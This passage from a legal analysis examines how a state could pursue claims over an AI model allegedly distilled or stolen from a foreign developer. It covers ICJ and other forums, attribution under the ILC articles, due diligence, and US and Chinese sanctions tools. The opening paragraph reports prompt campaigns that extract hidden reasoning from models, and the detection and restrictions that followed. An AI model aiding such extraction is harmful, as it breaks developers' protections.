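Hidden reasoning could change the answer. Many American developers conceal the step-by-step reasoning that their models produce before answering, so a distiller who extracts it has taken something the developer does try to keep secret. Sokhansanj concedes that full reasoning chains would be a different case, but in July saw no evidence that anyone was obtaining them. CNAS, however, says that carefully written prompts can still extract hidden reasoning from US models, and cites a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that Google detected. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to extract Claude's reasoning and restricted users from editing earlier parts of a conversation.

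These reports make the attempts hard to dispute but are weaker evidence that they succeeded. A model asked to explain itself may write a plausible account that differs from its hidden reasoning. If T's developer kept records of both, it could settle the point by comparing what the distiller received with what the model had actually produced. If the two match over thousands of requests, State A has a respectable trade-secret claim. Without that comparison, its better complaint is about how the distiller gained access to the model. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, also considers that the legal stakes depend on the means of access. In the United States, breaking terms of service is generally not a computer crime, but using false accounts to get around a ban may be.

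State B could also point to Elon Musk's testimony this year that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, which makes it awkward to call distillation theft only when foreigners do it. It could cite Tishler's doubts about how far trade-secret law reaches an innocent company that builds on a published student model. State A could therefore win against the firm that made S and still have no claim against the other companies in State B that host it.

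### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague hears cases only between states. About 75 states have consented in advance to cases from any other state that has done the same. Neither party to the real dispute is among them:

- *The United States* accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1946, reserving the right to decide for itself which matters were domestic. After the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for the Contra rebels, Washington gave notice on October 7, 1985 that it was withdrawing its acceptance, with effect from April 7, 1986.
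- *China's* Nationalist government accepted jurisdiction in October 1946. The People's Republic told the United Nations in December 1972 that it did not recognise that declaration, and it has never made one of its own.

If State A and State B both had declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction, each could still rely on the other's reservations. Norway defeated a French claim in 1957 by invoking France's own exception for matters that France considered domestic. Similarly, if the complainant had excluded national-security disputes from its declaration, State B could invoke that exclusion in its defence.

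A state can also consent through a clause in a particular treaty. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the protocol that sends disputes under the diplomatic convention to the ICJ, and China never joined it, so even the embassy claim would have no forum between them. The UN cybercrime convention provides for arbitration and then the ICJ, but a state may opt out when it joins.

State A could file anyway and invite State B to consent, as Djibouti did when it sued France in 2006. France agreed. Otherwise, the UN General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, for example on whether states must stop the hosting of stolen models. This would not require State B's consent, but the opinion would not be binding and would not decide where S came from. Even a binding judgment could be hard to enforce, because enforcement falls to the Security Council, where the United States and China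 both hold vetoes. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the Nicaragua judgment.

### Forums outside the Court

WTO members consented to panels when they joined. A respondent can delay a panel at the first meeting that considers the request, but the members must establish it at the next meeting unless all of them, including the complainant, agree not to. The WTO is the only standing forum in which the United States and China can bring each other to a hearing over a broad range of measures, but State A must present its grievance as a breach of a WTO agreement.

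Investment treaties let a firm sue a state directly, but the firm must have an investment in that state. T's developer excluded customers in State B and probably has no investment there. The maker of S might have one in State A, so such a treaty may help the accused side more. The United States and China have no bilateral investment treaty.

The remaining option is a tribunal that the two states create for the dispute. Its great advantage is that they can agree on the law as well as the judges. After the American Civil War, the United States claimed compensation from Britain for letting private shipyards build warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*. The two governments wrote rules on a neutral state's duties into a treaty in 1871. Britain denied that those rules had been law when the ships sailed but agreed that the arbitrators should apply them. Sixteen months later, the arbitrators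 awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. State A and State B could likewise agree on rules for distillation and have the tribunal apply them, without settling whether distillation was unlawful when it took place.

State B would need a reason to sign. Iran, for example, accepted a claims tribunal in 1981 as part of the deal that released its frozen assets and the American hostages. State B's most likely reason is relief from sanctions, which State A could suspend while the tribunal works and restore if State B stops cooperating.

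| Forum | Who can sue | Over which rule | Can the respondent block it? | What it can order | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ | States | Any international rule within the scope of consent | Yes, unless it has already consented | An end to the breach, and reparation; interim orders | 3 to 5 years or more; interim orders in weeks |
| WTO panel | WTO members | WTO agreements | No, but it can appeal to an Appellate Body unable to take new cases since December 2019 | A change to the offending measure; if that fails, members can authorise trade retaliation | 1 to 3 years |
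| Investment tribunal | A firm with an investment in the respondent state | The investment treaty | Usually not, if the treaty already gives consent | Mainly compensation | 3 to 5 years |
| Ad hoc arbitration or claims commission | States, and firms if the agreement allows | Whatever the special agreement specifies | Yes, by refusing to sign | Whatever the agreement allows | 1 to 4 years for one dispute; decades for thousands of claims |
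| Body under a future AI treaty | Parties to the treaty | The treaty | Depends on the text | Could include inspection and withdrawal of a model | Depends on the text |
| State A's own agencies | State A | State A's law | No | Sanctions, export bans, prosecution | Weeks to months |

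## When a state answers for a model built by a private firm

Even if State A finds a rule that binds State B and a forum that can apply it, State B will reply that a private firm built Model S. Under international law, that defence usually succeeds. The standard guide to the exceptions is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as customary law.

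Under Article 2, a state is responsible when an act or failure to act is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes. Those obligations come from treaties and customary law, not from the Articles.

State A has to attribute specific acts to State B, and several acts are involved. Somebody took T's weights or collected its answers. The firm trained S and published it, other companies host it, and State B's own agencies may use it. State B could be responsible for one of these acts but not the others.

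### When conduct counts as the state's own

*State organs (Article 4).* A state answers for all its organs, from ministries and courts down to local councils. If an officer of State B's intelligence service recruited the employee who smuggled out T's weights, State B committed that act. Under Article 7, this is true even if the officer exceeded orders. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because they had used their official position and means. State B would not be responsible if an officer bought the file privately for a friend's company, without using official position or means.

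*Private bodies with public powers (Article 5).* Some states let companies guard prisoners or run immigration checks, and only those acts of the company count as the state's. In the International Law Commission's example of a railway with police powers, arrests are acts of the state but ticket sales are not. If State B had authorised the firm to license other developers' models, the firm's licensing decisions would be attributable to State B, but its training of S would not.

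*Instructions, direction or control (Article 8).* Most arguments about a private developer will end up under this article. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that State A complains of. An order to collect T's answers through false accounts would qualify, but an order to match T's performance within a year probably would not, because a state that gives lawful instructions is not generally responsible when someone carries them out unlawfully.

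State ownership of the firm would not be enough on its own to make the state responsible. When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized an American firm's property, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to the state where the state used its shares or its control to obtain a particular result.

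Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it as its own afterwards. The ICJ did not attribute the militants' initial seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 to Iran, but it did attribute the continued occupation once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had decided to maintain it as a means of pressure. Praise alone is not adoption, so State B would not become responsible for the conduct of S's makers just because a minister congratulated them. A decree that S is a national asset and will stay online despite State A's protests would come much closer to adoption, at least of the hosting. The Chinese government's replies to the American accusation do not adopt Moonshot's conduct as China's own.

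### How much control is enough

The leading case on control is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, and the ICJ held it responsible for that support. The Court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, even though the rebels depended heavily on American help. Attribution would have required the United States to have "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

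In 1999 the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test in *Tadić*. The tribunal asked whether Belgrade had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces, meaning that it paid and equipped them and also helped plan and supervise their military operations. The test did not require tracing each operation to an order.

The ICJ kept to its stricter test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007. Serbia had paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers and given their army considerable support, but the Court required proof of instructions or effective control for each operation in which violations occurred. It found neither for the massacre at Srebrenica. According to the Court's summary of the judgment, a group can also count as a state organ if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state and is merely its instrument. The Bosnian Serb army had too much autonomy to meet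 this test.

The decision remains controversial. In his dissent (International Court of Justice, 2007), Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh argued for the overall control test where a state and a group share the aim of committing international crimes. In *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, Cassese (2007) also defended this looser test, which he had helped write as a judge in *Tadić*.

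State A would gain little from the overall control test. The *Tadić* judges designed it for organised armed groups, and still required specific instructions, or public approval afterwards, when individuals or loosely organised groups had acted. Distillation by a software company involves neither an armed group nor an international crime. The "complete dependence" test might be more useful against a reseller. If State B's intelligence service set up a shell company whose only business was opening accounts with T's developer, a tribunal could treat the company as part of the state.

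The table applies both tests to facts State A might prove about the firm that distilled T. The last column concerns the other basis for holding State B responsible, its own failure to act.

| Fact about State B | Effective control | Overall control, if it applied to firms | Use in a claim that State B failed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials ordered the firm to distil T | Attributable, since an instruction suffices | Attributable | Hardly needed |
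| A state fund paid for S | Not attributable | Not enough alone | Shows influence over the firm |
| A ministry supplied the chips | Not attributable | Not enough alone | Shows that State B could have set conditions |
| The army buys S | Not attributable unless the army directed the collection of answers | Not enough unless officers helped plan and supervise the work | Shows influence and perhaps knowledge |
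| Officials knew and did nothing | Not attributable | Not enough | Central, if State B had a duty to act |

Funding the firm and supplying it with chips are still State B's own acts, just as aiding the Contras was the United States' own act. State A could complain about these acts directly, but it would need a rule against subsidising or equipping an AI developer, and general international law has none.

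### The state's own failure to act

State A does not need to attribute the firm's conduct to State B if it complains instead about State B's own failure to act. The classic authority is *Corfu Channel* (1949), which arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than forty sailors. The ICJ did not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. It held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". The Court added that controlling a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of everything that happens there.

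Later cases turned this into a standard of reasonable effort, or due diligence. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about a privately owned mill on Uruguay's side of a shared river. The ICJ said that Uruguay had to adopt suitable rules and also show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". Argentina proved that Uruguay had failed to give proper notice, but not that it had breached its duty to prevent pollution. The *Bosnian Genocide* judgment treated committing genocide and failing to prevent it as separate claims. Serbia was not responsible for committing the genocide, but it had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent it, because it had influence over the killers and could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk.

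The ICJ gave its fullest account of due diligence in its advisory opinion on climate change of July 2025. In the text that the United Nations circulated, the Court explains that a state must regulate private emitters, and that if it fails to, the failure is its own conduct. Nobody then needs to attribute the companies' emissions to it. What the state must do depends on:

- *its means*, since a rich state with capable regulators must do more than a poor one;
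- *what is known about the risk*, which the state must also make some effort to find out;
- *the seriousness and likelihood of the harm*, which in the case of the climate made the standard "stringent".

In the case of Model S, this would require State B to make it an offence to obtain access with false credentials, to investigate when State A sends a credible list of accounts, and to stop the firm if the list proves accurate. State B would not have to guarantee that no firm ever distils T. A state with a large AI regulator could not easily claim that it lacked the expertise.

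The climate opinion is a weaker precedent on harm. The Court relied on a scientific consensus built over decades, and no such consensus exists for distillation. Even Just Security accepts that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improves the student model. State B would also object that the opinion concerns the environment, and that a duty to limit pollution does not imply a duty to protect a foreign company's revenue.

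### Does the duty extend to computer networks and trade secrets?

Governments disagree about whether international law requires due diligence for cyber operations. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, recommended as a voluntary norm that states not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia, Finland and Japan have since said that international law already imposes such a duty. The United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have said they are not convinced, and the United States has not endorsed such a duty as binding.

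Scholars are divided too. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual project, has defended a binding duty, and the Manual's experts adopted one. Eric Jensen and Sean Watts warned in 2017 that such a duty could make conflicts more likely, because every state that failed to stop a hacker would expose itself to lawful retaliation. Antonio Coco and Talita Dias argued in 2021 that a single cyber rule is unnecessary, since a patchwork of existing duties to prevent harm already covers much of what happens online.

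It is also unclear whether the duty covers the theft of trade secrets. The Tallinn version applies only to operations that affect a right of the other state and have serious adverse consequences for it. When a private actor carries out the operation, the experts' test is whether it would have been unlawful had the host state done it. For trade secrets, that depends on whether economic espionage by a state is unlawful, which remains unresolved. Russell Buchan considers such espionage a violation of sovereignty and also thinks states must prevent private actors from causing harm across borders through computer networks. David Fidler was much more sceptical in 2013, finding little in existing law that covers the theft of commercial secrets and little interest among governments in changing that.

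Fidler's view still seems closer to what states do. The governments that accept a cyber duty do not appear to have applied it to a private company's trade secrets. The United States, which has complained most about commercial theft, relied on the political pledges of 2015. State A has a plausible claim if State B knowingly let hackers on its territory break into the servers holding T's weights, provided both states share the French view of sovereignty. If the firm only bought T's answers under false names, State A would need a tribunal to extend the law twice, first to cyber operations in general and then to conduct that might be lawful even if State B had done it itself.

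A treaty that required states to prevent firms from making or hosting derivatives would remove both difficulties, because State A would only have to show that State B's efforts fell short of what the treaty required.

### What "awareness" proves in the 2026 dispute

Descriptions of the Chinese campaigns often blur the difference between a company's location and a government's involvement. In April, Axios called the accused actors "China-backed", although it reported that the White House memo described them as mostly based in China. In September, CyberScoop reported that the scale of the campaigns showed that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy, but the sentence it quoted from the US agencies was about the companies and "their AI development strategy". According to CyberInsider, the agencies said the companies had likely acted with the government's awareness.

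If that is all the United States can prove, it cannot attribute the campaigns to China. Under Article 8, it would need evidence that an official told a company to distil American models or directed how it did so. A policy encouraging distillation in general, like the January package that Reuters found, is not an instruction to open false accounts with Anthropic.

What China knew matters more to a claim that it failed to act, and here the dates help the United States. The Chinese embassy answered the White House accusation in April, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released Fable. Beijing therefore knew of the allegation before Moonshot could have collected any of Fable's answers as an unauthorised customer. If a duty of due diligence applied, China would have had to make inquiries after this much warning, even though an allegation is not proof. The July talks in Chengdu gave more specific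 notice, but too late to have much bearing on K3. The United States would have to show what it told the Chinese officials and what they then did.

Washington's greater problem is legal. It would be bringing a claim over conduct that its own export rules did not prohibit while Fable was on sale, and relying on a duty that it has not accepted as binding.

### Military-civil fusion

Some American arguments rely on military-civil fusion, China's policy of moving technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. It also cites an analysis of nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contracts that found systematic routes from commercial laboratories to military users, and quotes US officials who say that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations.

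These facts may well justify American sanctions, which do not require a finding that China is responsible under international law. They are poor evidence for attribution because they show what the armed forces did with models that companies had already built, whereas Article 8 concerns who controlled the building. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, but the power to give orders is not evidence that anyone used it.

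Military-civil fusion is better evidence that China could have stopped the campaigns than that they were China's own acts. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, close political, military and financial links were not enough to make the killings Serbia's own acts, but they were a main reason the Court expected Serbia to use its influence. A government that finances AI developers, buys their products and can order them to cooperate will struggle to argue that it could not have made Moonshot answer questions about its accounts.

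The military contracts also bear on a separate act, the use of a derivative. If the Chinese army runs one, that use is the conduct of a state organ and needs no further attribution. The United States would still have to identify a rule that the use breaks.

### Would every state become liable for its firms?

State B will warn that if funding, contracts and general knowledge are enough for attribution, every government will answer for everything its technology companies do. This is a sound objection to broad attribution, which the United States has reason to worry about. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a military contract made a developer's conduct attributable to the state, foreign governments could hold the United States responsible for how those companies gathered books and articles by foreign citizens.

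The International Law Commission wrote the attribution rules partly to prevent this, out of respect for the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The objection is much weaker against due diligence, because a state breaches that duty only through its own inaction. State A must show that State B knew or should have known of a serious risk, had reasonable means to reduce it and did not use them, so most governments would not be liable for most of what their companies do. The duty would also be reciprocal. The United States would have to investigate if China sent it credible evidence that an American company was using false accounts to distil a Chinese model.

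### States that host or use a model built elsewhere

Suppose a company in State C, which had no part in making S, downloads the published weights and offers the model to customers. State C is not responsible for the firm's conduct in State B or for its own company's. It also has no duty to help remedy a wrong that State B has already committed. The International Law Commission found that third states have no general duty to suppress such acts afterwards, except in serious cases involving the most fundamental rules, such as those against genocide and aggression. State C would have to act only if a treaty obliged it to.

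State C's position is different if it helps while the wrong is going on. Say State B's intelligence service steals T's weights, and State C lends it a government computing centre to fine-tune them. Article 16 makes State C responsible for its assistance if three conditions hold:

- State C knows the circumstances that make State B's conduct unlawful.
- It intends to facilitate that conduct, and its help contributes significantly.
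- The conduct would also be unlawful if State C did it, so a treaty that only State A and State B have signed is not enough.

Article 16 covers help from one state to another, so a private data centre that rents servers to the firm does not make State C an accomplice. This is relevant to Moonshot's alleged use of servers in Thailand, which US officials have mentioned.

If State C's tax office installs S, the installation is State C's own act, but installing a publicly available model breaches no general rule. It may breach a treaty against using listed derivatives, or an obligation to protect trade secrets if State C knows that S is a renamed copy of T. The trade secret argument gets weaker as the weights spread, because it is hard to treat a model as secret when anyone can download it. Downloading and using S does not make State C responsible for how S was made. For that, State C would have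 to clearly adopt the earlier conduct as its own.

Suppose a treaty requires its parties to take reasonable steps against hosting. State C may argue that removing its copies of S would be pointless while thousands remain elsewhere. The *Bosnian Genocide* judgment suggests that this would not be a complete defence, since the Court found it enough that Serbia had means to try to stop the massacre and plainly did not use them, without proof that it could have succeeded. State C would probably satisfy the treaty by ordering large hosting companies to remove S once it received credible notice. The treaty could not reasonably require it to search every private computer, and State A could hardly demand that, since its own citizens will have downloaded S as well.

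## Domestic sanctions: how one state decides alone

State A can avoid the problems of consent and attribution by using its own law to punish the firm that made Model S. Governments are most likely to do this because they need nobody's agreement and can act within weeks. It also means that State A decides whether its own accusation is true. The American instruments differ in what officials must find, whether the firm sees the evidence and how closely a court will examine it. Whether sanctions breach trade law or count as lawful countermeasures is a separate matter.

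### Putting a firm on the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides which firms go on the Entity List. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with Treasury joining where appropriate, and any of them can propose a name. Under the export regulations (15 CFR 744.11), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the firm has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A majority vote is enough to list a firm, though an outvoted agency can appeal, ultimately to the President. The firm has no part in the process and usually learns of the decision from the Federal Register, which prints a short explanation but none of the underlying evidence.

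A listed firm can petition in writing for removal, which requires a unanimous vote. Suppose State A copies this procedure and five agencies vote. Three of them can put S's maker on the list, and any one of them can then block its removal. The firm has to rebut a file it has not seen, and the American regulations allow no administrative appeal if the committee refuses the petition.

Listing cuts the firm off from American goods, software and technology unless the supplier obtains a licence. It does not freeze the firm's money or stop Americans from downloading S. If CNAS is right that answering prompts is not an export, listing does not even require T's developer to close the firm's accounts.

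The effect of listing a developer can be limited. Commerce listed Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Z.AI kept releasing new models, and twenty months later, in September, US agencies named it among six developers they accused of distillation.

Commerce does not appear to have listed any Chinese developer for distillation. Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to do so in mid-November. The most likely reason for holding back is the trade truce that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in October 2025, under which China suspended its broadest controls on rare-earth exports. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the American think tank IAPS, expected export controls to be on the agenda when Trump visited China in May. Listing Moonshot would also achieve less now than a year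 ago, because the rule of November 19 already restricts Chinese companies' access to computing power.

### Freezing assets and stopping imports

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block a firm's property in the United States, which also stops Americans from dealing with the firm. Since 2015 an executive order under the act has covered significant theft of trade secrets by cyber means for commercial advantage, as well as firms that knowingly use secrets stolen that way. The order fits the theft of T's weights by a hacker better than theft by an employee who walks out with a drive, and it fits distillation only if T's answers contain a trade secret.

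Even a blocking order might not stop Americans from obtaining S. IEEPA does not let the President regulate the import of "information or informational materials", and published weights may qualify. Two federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they stopped restrictions on TikTok.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 does not require cyber means. It covers foreign persons who knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The act does not define "significant", but the theft must be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to national security, foreign policy, the economy or financial stability. The President must impose at least five of twelve sanctions on a company that he identifies, and may waive them in the national interest. The menu includes:

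- blocking the company's property or putting it on the Entity List;
- barring it from government contracts or large American bank loans;
- banning investment in its shares and debt, or excluding its officers from the country.

In February 2026 the United States used this act against Operation Zero, a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools stolen by an employee of an American defence contractor. The employee had already pleaded guilty in a US court. If an employee smuggled out T's weights, State A could likewise prosecute the employee first and then use the court record against the firm. That record would support the government's claim that the weights were stolen, but State A would still have to show that the firm knew what it was receiving.

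A case under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 is much more like a trial. T's developer, not the government, would file the complaint with the US International Trade Commission, an independent agency. An administrative law judge hears both sides, and their outside lawyers can see confidential documents under a protective order. The commission can exclude goods made with stolen secrets even when the theft happened abroad, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2011 in a case about Chinese railway wheels.

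Section 337 offers the American procedure that would test the evidence best, but it applies only to imported "articles". In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a company in Pakistan sent digital models of teeth to Texas, where an affiliate used them to make dental aligners. The same appeals court held that only material things count as articles, so the commission could not exclude the files. T's developer could therefore ask the commission to block laptops or robots that arrive with S installed, but not downloads of S, even though downloading is the usual way AI models cross borders.

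### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on April 15, would give the government a procedure designed to address distillation. IAPS reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, after an amendment moved most of the work from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

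The bill's central offence is a "model extraction attack". An attacker commits it by extracting a closed American model's capabilities without authority in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The offence also requires the attacker to get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances, including the volume and pattern of queries, their concentration on particular abilities, coordination between accounts and a match with another model's development timeline.

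Several consequences follow from this wording:

- *Nobody has to compare the models.* The firm in State B would commit an attack by collecting T's answers for training, even if it never used them in S.
- *Stolen weights fall outside the definition*, which depends on "querying" a model. The weights rule of 2025 covered copied files and largely missed students; this bill does the reverse.
- *Americans are exempt and allies are not.* Only foreign persons can be "entities of concern", so the bill would not touch xAI for distilling OpenAI's models. But any foreign person who carries out an attack qualifies, and a British university that trained a small model in breach of a provider's terms could be caught.

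*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill but calls for targeted changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. The British example suggests one possible change, which is to require deception or a minimum scale before a breach of terms alone counts as an attack.

If the bill became law, the government would have 180 days to assess which entities had carried out attacks or sold access through fraudulent accounts. It would also have to identify any government agencies in countries such as China that had given them material assistance, which could later help with attribution. It would have to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment and provide annual updates for three years. The report would be unclassified but could have a classified annex.

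The government would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those it found had carried out or directed attacks in the past year. The section creating the list provides no hearing before a firm is named and no procedure for removing it. The government also may not publish a model owner's confidential information without the owner's permission, so Moonshot could be listed without ever seeing Anthropic's logs.

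The 210-day deadline also applies to a committee vote on the Entity List, but the drafting seems faulty. The vote covers entities identified through the routine monitoring that begins after the first assessment. If that assessment takes the full 180 days, officials would have 30 days to find new attacks and vote on the entities behind them. Read literally, the bill would not require a vote on the firms named in the first assessment, presumably the ones Congress has in mind. The committee could still list those firms under its existing powers. The clause on blocking sanctions does cover them, but it provides only that the President "may" act.

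IAPS also identifies a gap in how the bill treats extraction. The bill does not class it as trade-secret theft, so a finding under it would not provide a basis for sanctions under the 2022 act. IAPS proposes a clause that would deem every identified attacker to have engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft. The clause would be convenient for the government, but Congress would be declaring that a model's ordinary answers can contain a trade secret, which no court has yet accepted. A clause limited to the extraction of hidden reasoning would be easier to defend.

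In June, Huizenga tried to add the bill to the annual defence bill as its own division, through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). On August 5, the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) announced a separate bipartisan bill in the Senate. Its sponsors include Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee.

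*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Scott gave the last approval needed to add three export-control bills to the defence package. They cover chip sales, the tracking of exported chips and chipmaking equipment. The model theft bill was not among them. The December 8 text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has nine divisions, none of them devoted to model theft. Any model theft provisions that survived would have to be in a broader division, so a lawyer should treat the model theft bill as a proposal unless the enacted text contains it.

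| Instrument | What officials must find | Must S derive from T? | Who can test the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe that the firm acted against US security or foreign policy | No | Courts, but almost never on the facts |
| IEEPA blocking order | Conduct covered by an executive order, such as cyber theft of trade secrets | Not for the theft itself; relevant if the charge is using the secret | Courts, deferentially and sometimes on secret evidence |
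| 2022 intellectual property act | Knowing and significant theft of trade secrets, or benefit from it | Relevant if the charge is benefiting from someone else's theft | Courts, deferentially |
| Section 337 | An unfair act in importing goods, and usually injury to a US industry | Normally yes, if S itself is the complaint | A judge at the trade commission, then an appeals court |
| Proposed model theft act | Unauthorised querying in order to build or improve a model | No | Courts, probably, for the public list; almost never for the Entity List |

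### What a listed firm can contest in court

A firm on the Entity List has very few grounds for challenging its listing in court. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which American courts normally review whether an agency acted reasonably and on adequate evidence. The leading case is *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had listed a textile company in Xinjiang over forced labour, and the company argued that the export-control statute did not allow listings for human-rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company could win only by showing that Commerce had clearly violated a specific command in the statute. The company had not shown this, so it did not get an injunction. The court did not have to decide whether the company had used forced labour, because the appeal was about Commerce's powers.

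Moonshot would face the same obstacle. It might argue that distillation is a commercial matter, but this is a poor argument because the statute's term "foreign policy" is so broad. Constitutional claims remain possible in principle. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the same court held that a Chinese-owned company with property in the United States was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond before the government took that property away. A foreign firm with no property or presence in the country generally cannot claim this protection.

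Firms do better where the Administrative Procedure Act applies. In January 2021 the Pentagon designated the phone maker Xiaomi a Communist Chinese military company, a label that barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. In March a federal judge issued an injunction, finding that these facts did not show the connection to the Chinese military that the statute required. In May the Pentagon agreed to remove the designation.

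Later rulings have favoured the government. In July 2025 a district judge upheld the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, under a newer and broader statute. The judge accepted that technology with substantial civilian and military uses could contribute to China's defence industry. In September the same judge rejected most of the Pentagon's reasons for listing the drone maker DJI but upheld the listing because one adequate ground was enough.

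Courts can review blocking orders in the same way, but the government can show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the firm. The judge can notice that a document does not support the government's summary of it, but only the firm is likely to know that an account belonged to someone else or that a training run ended before the alleged queries began.

The section creating the proposed public list contains no exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a firm could probably challenge its listing much as Xiaomi did. But if Commerce used the same evidence to put that firm on the Entity List, the firm would face the same limits on court review as Changji Esquel, even though an Entity List designation does far more damage.

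### What evidence would survive review

If State A's courts review sanctions the way American courts review blocking orders, its lawyers need evidence that supports the finding the law requires. For the smuggled weights, a lineage test on the published copy of S would be strong evidence that the firm had used T, especially if someone other than T's developer ran the test. State A would add the employee's access records and any evidence that the firm knew where the file came from. For distillation, it should start with the original account logs and the technical data tying those accounts to the firm. Similarities in writing style or test scores would add little, and a government that relied on them alone would repeat the Pentagon's mistake with Xiaomi.

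State A also has to put the evidence on file before it decides. American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so a lineage test that State A commissions after the firm sues would come too late. If its own scientists reported that independent training could explain S equally well, the officials should explain in the file why they reached a different view.

In Moonshot's case, this favours a modest accusation. Anthropic's September figures on false accounts and relayed requests, backed by the original logs, would probably support a finding that Moonshot obtained Claude's answers by deception. A finding that K3 derives from Fable would need evidence that nobody has published. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI goes further and describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' development strategy. A careful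 drafter would leave that claim out of a sanctions order, because the order does not need it and the firm would attack it first.

A sanction drafted in this way leaves open whether the model is a derivative. If an international tribunal later has to decide where S came from, it should give State A's listing of the firm almost no weight as evidence, however it assesses the logs.

### China's counterparts

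China has built a similar set of instruments, which it could use to carry out the countermeasures it threatened in September.

- *The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021)* allows the government to act against anyone who directly or indirectly helps to make or carry out discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. It can deny visas, freeze property in China and ban dealings. Chinese companies can also sue those who carry out the foreign measures.
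- *The unreliable entity list*, which the Commerce Ministry created in 2020, covers foreign firms that endanger China's security or cut off Chinese companies in a discriminatory way. The ministry can bar them from trading with or investing in China. It first used the list in February 2023, against Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary over arms sales to Taiwan.
- *The export-control list* bans Chinese exporters from supplying listed foreign firms with dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. In January 2025 the ministry put 28 American companies on it, most of them in the defence industry.

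Anthropic would be an awkward target because it has little business in China to lose. Beijing would do more damage by restricting materials that American chip and equipment makers need, or by acting against a cloud company that has Chinese customers and has cut off Moonshot to comply with US sanctions. That company could be sued in China for refusing to serve Moonshot, even though serving it could bring an American penalty.

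The Chinese law could also discourage witnesses. An American developer that gives Commerce its logs is arguably helping to prepare sanctions, which is a serious risk if it has staff or factories in China. The House bill's confidentiality provision therefore helps the companies that supply evidence, even though it keeps information from the accused firm.

Chinese procedure is no more independent than American procedure. Decisions under the 2021 law are final, so the target cannot appeal to a court. Under the rules for the unreliable entity list, a foreign firm can state its case during an investigation, which is more than the Entity List offers. But the ministry may skip the investigation when it considers the facts clear.

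### Leverage and the missing judge

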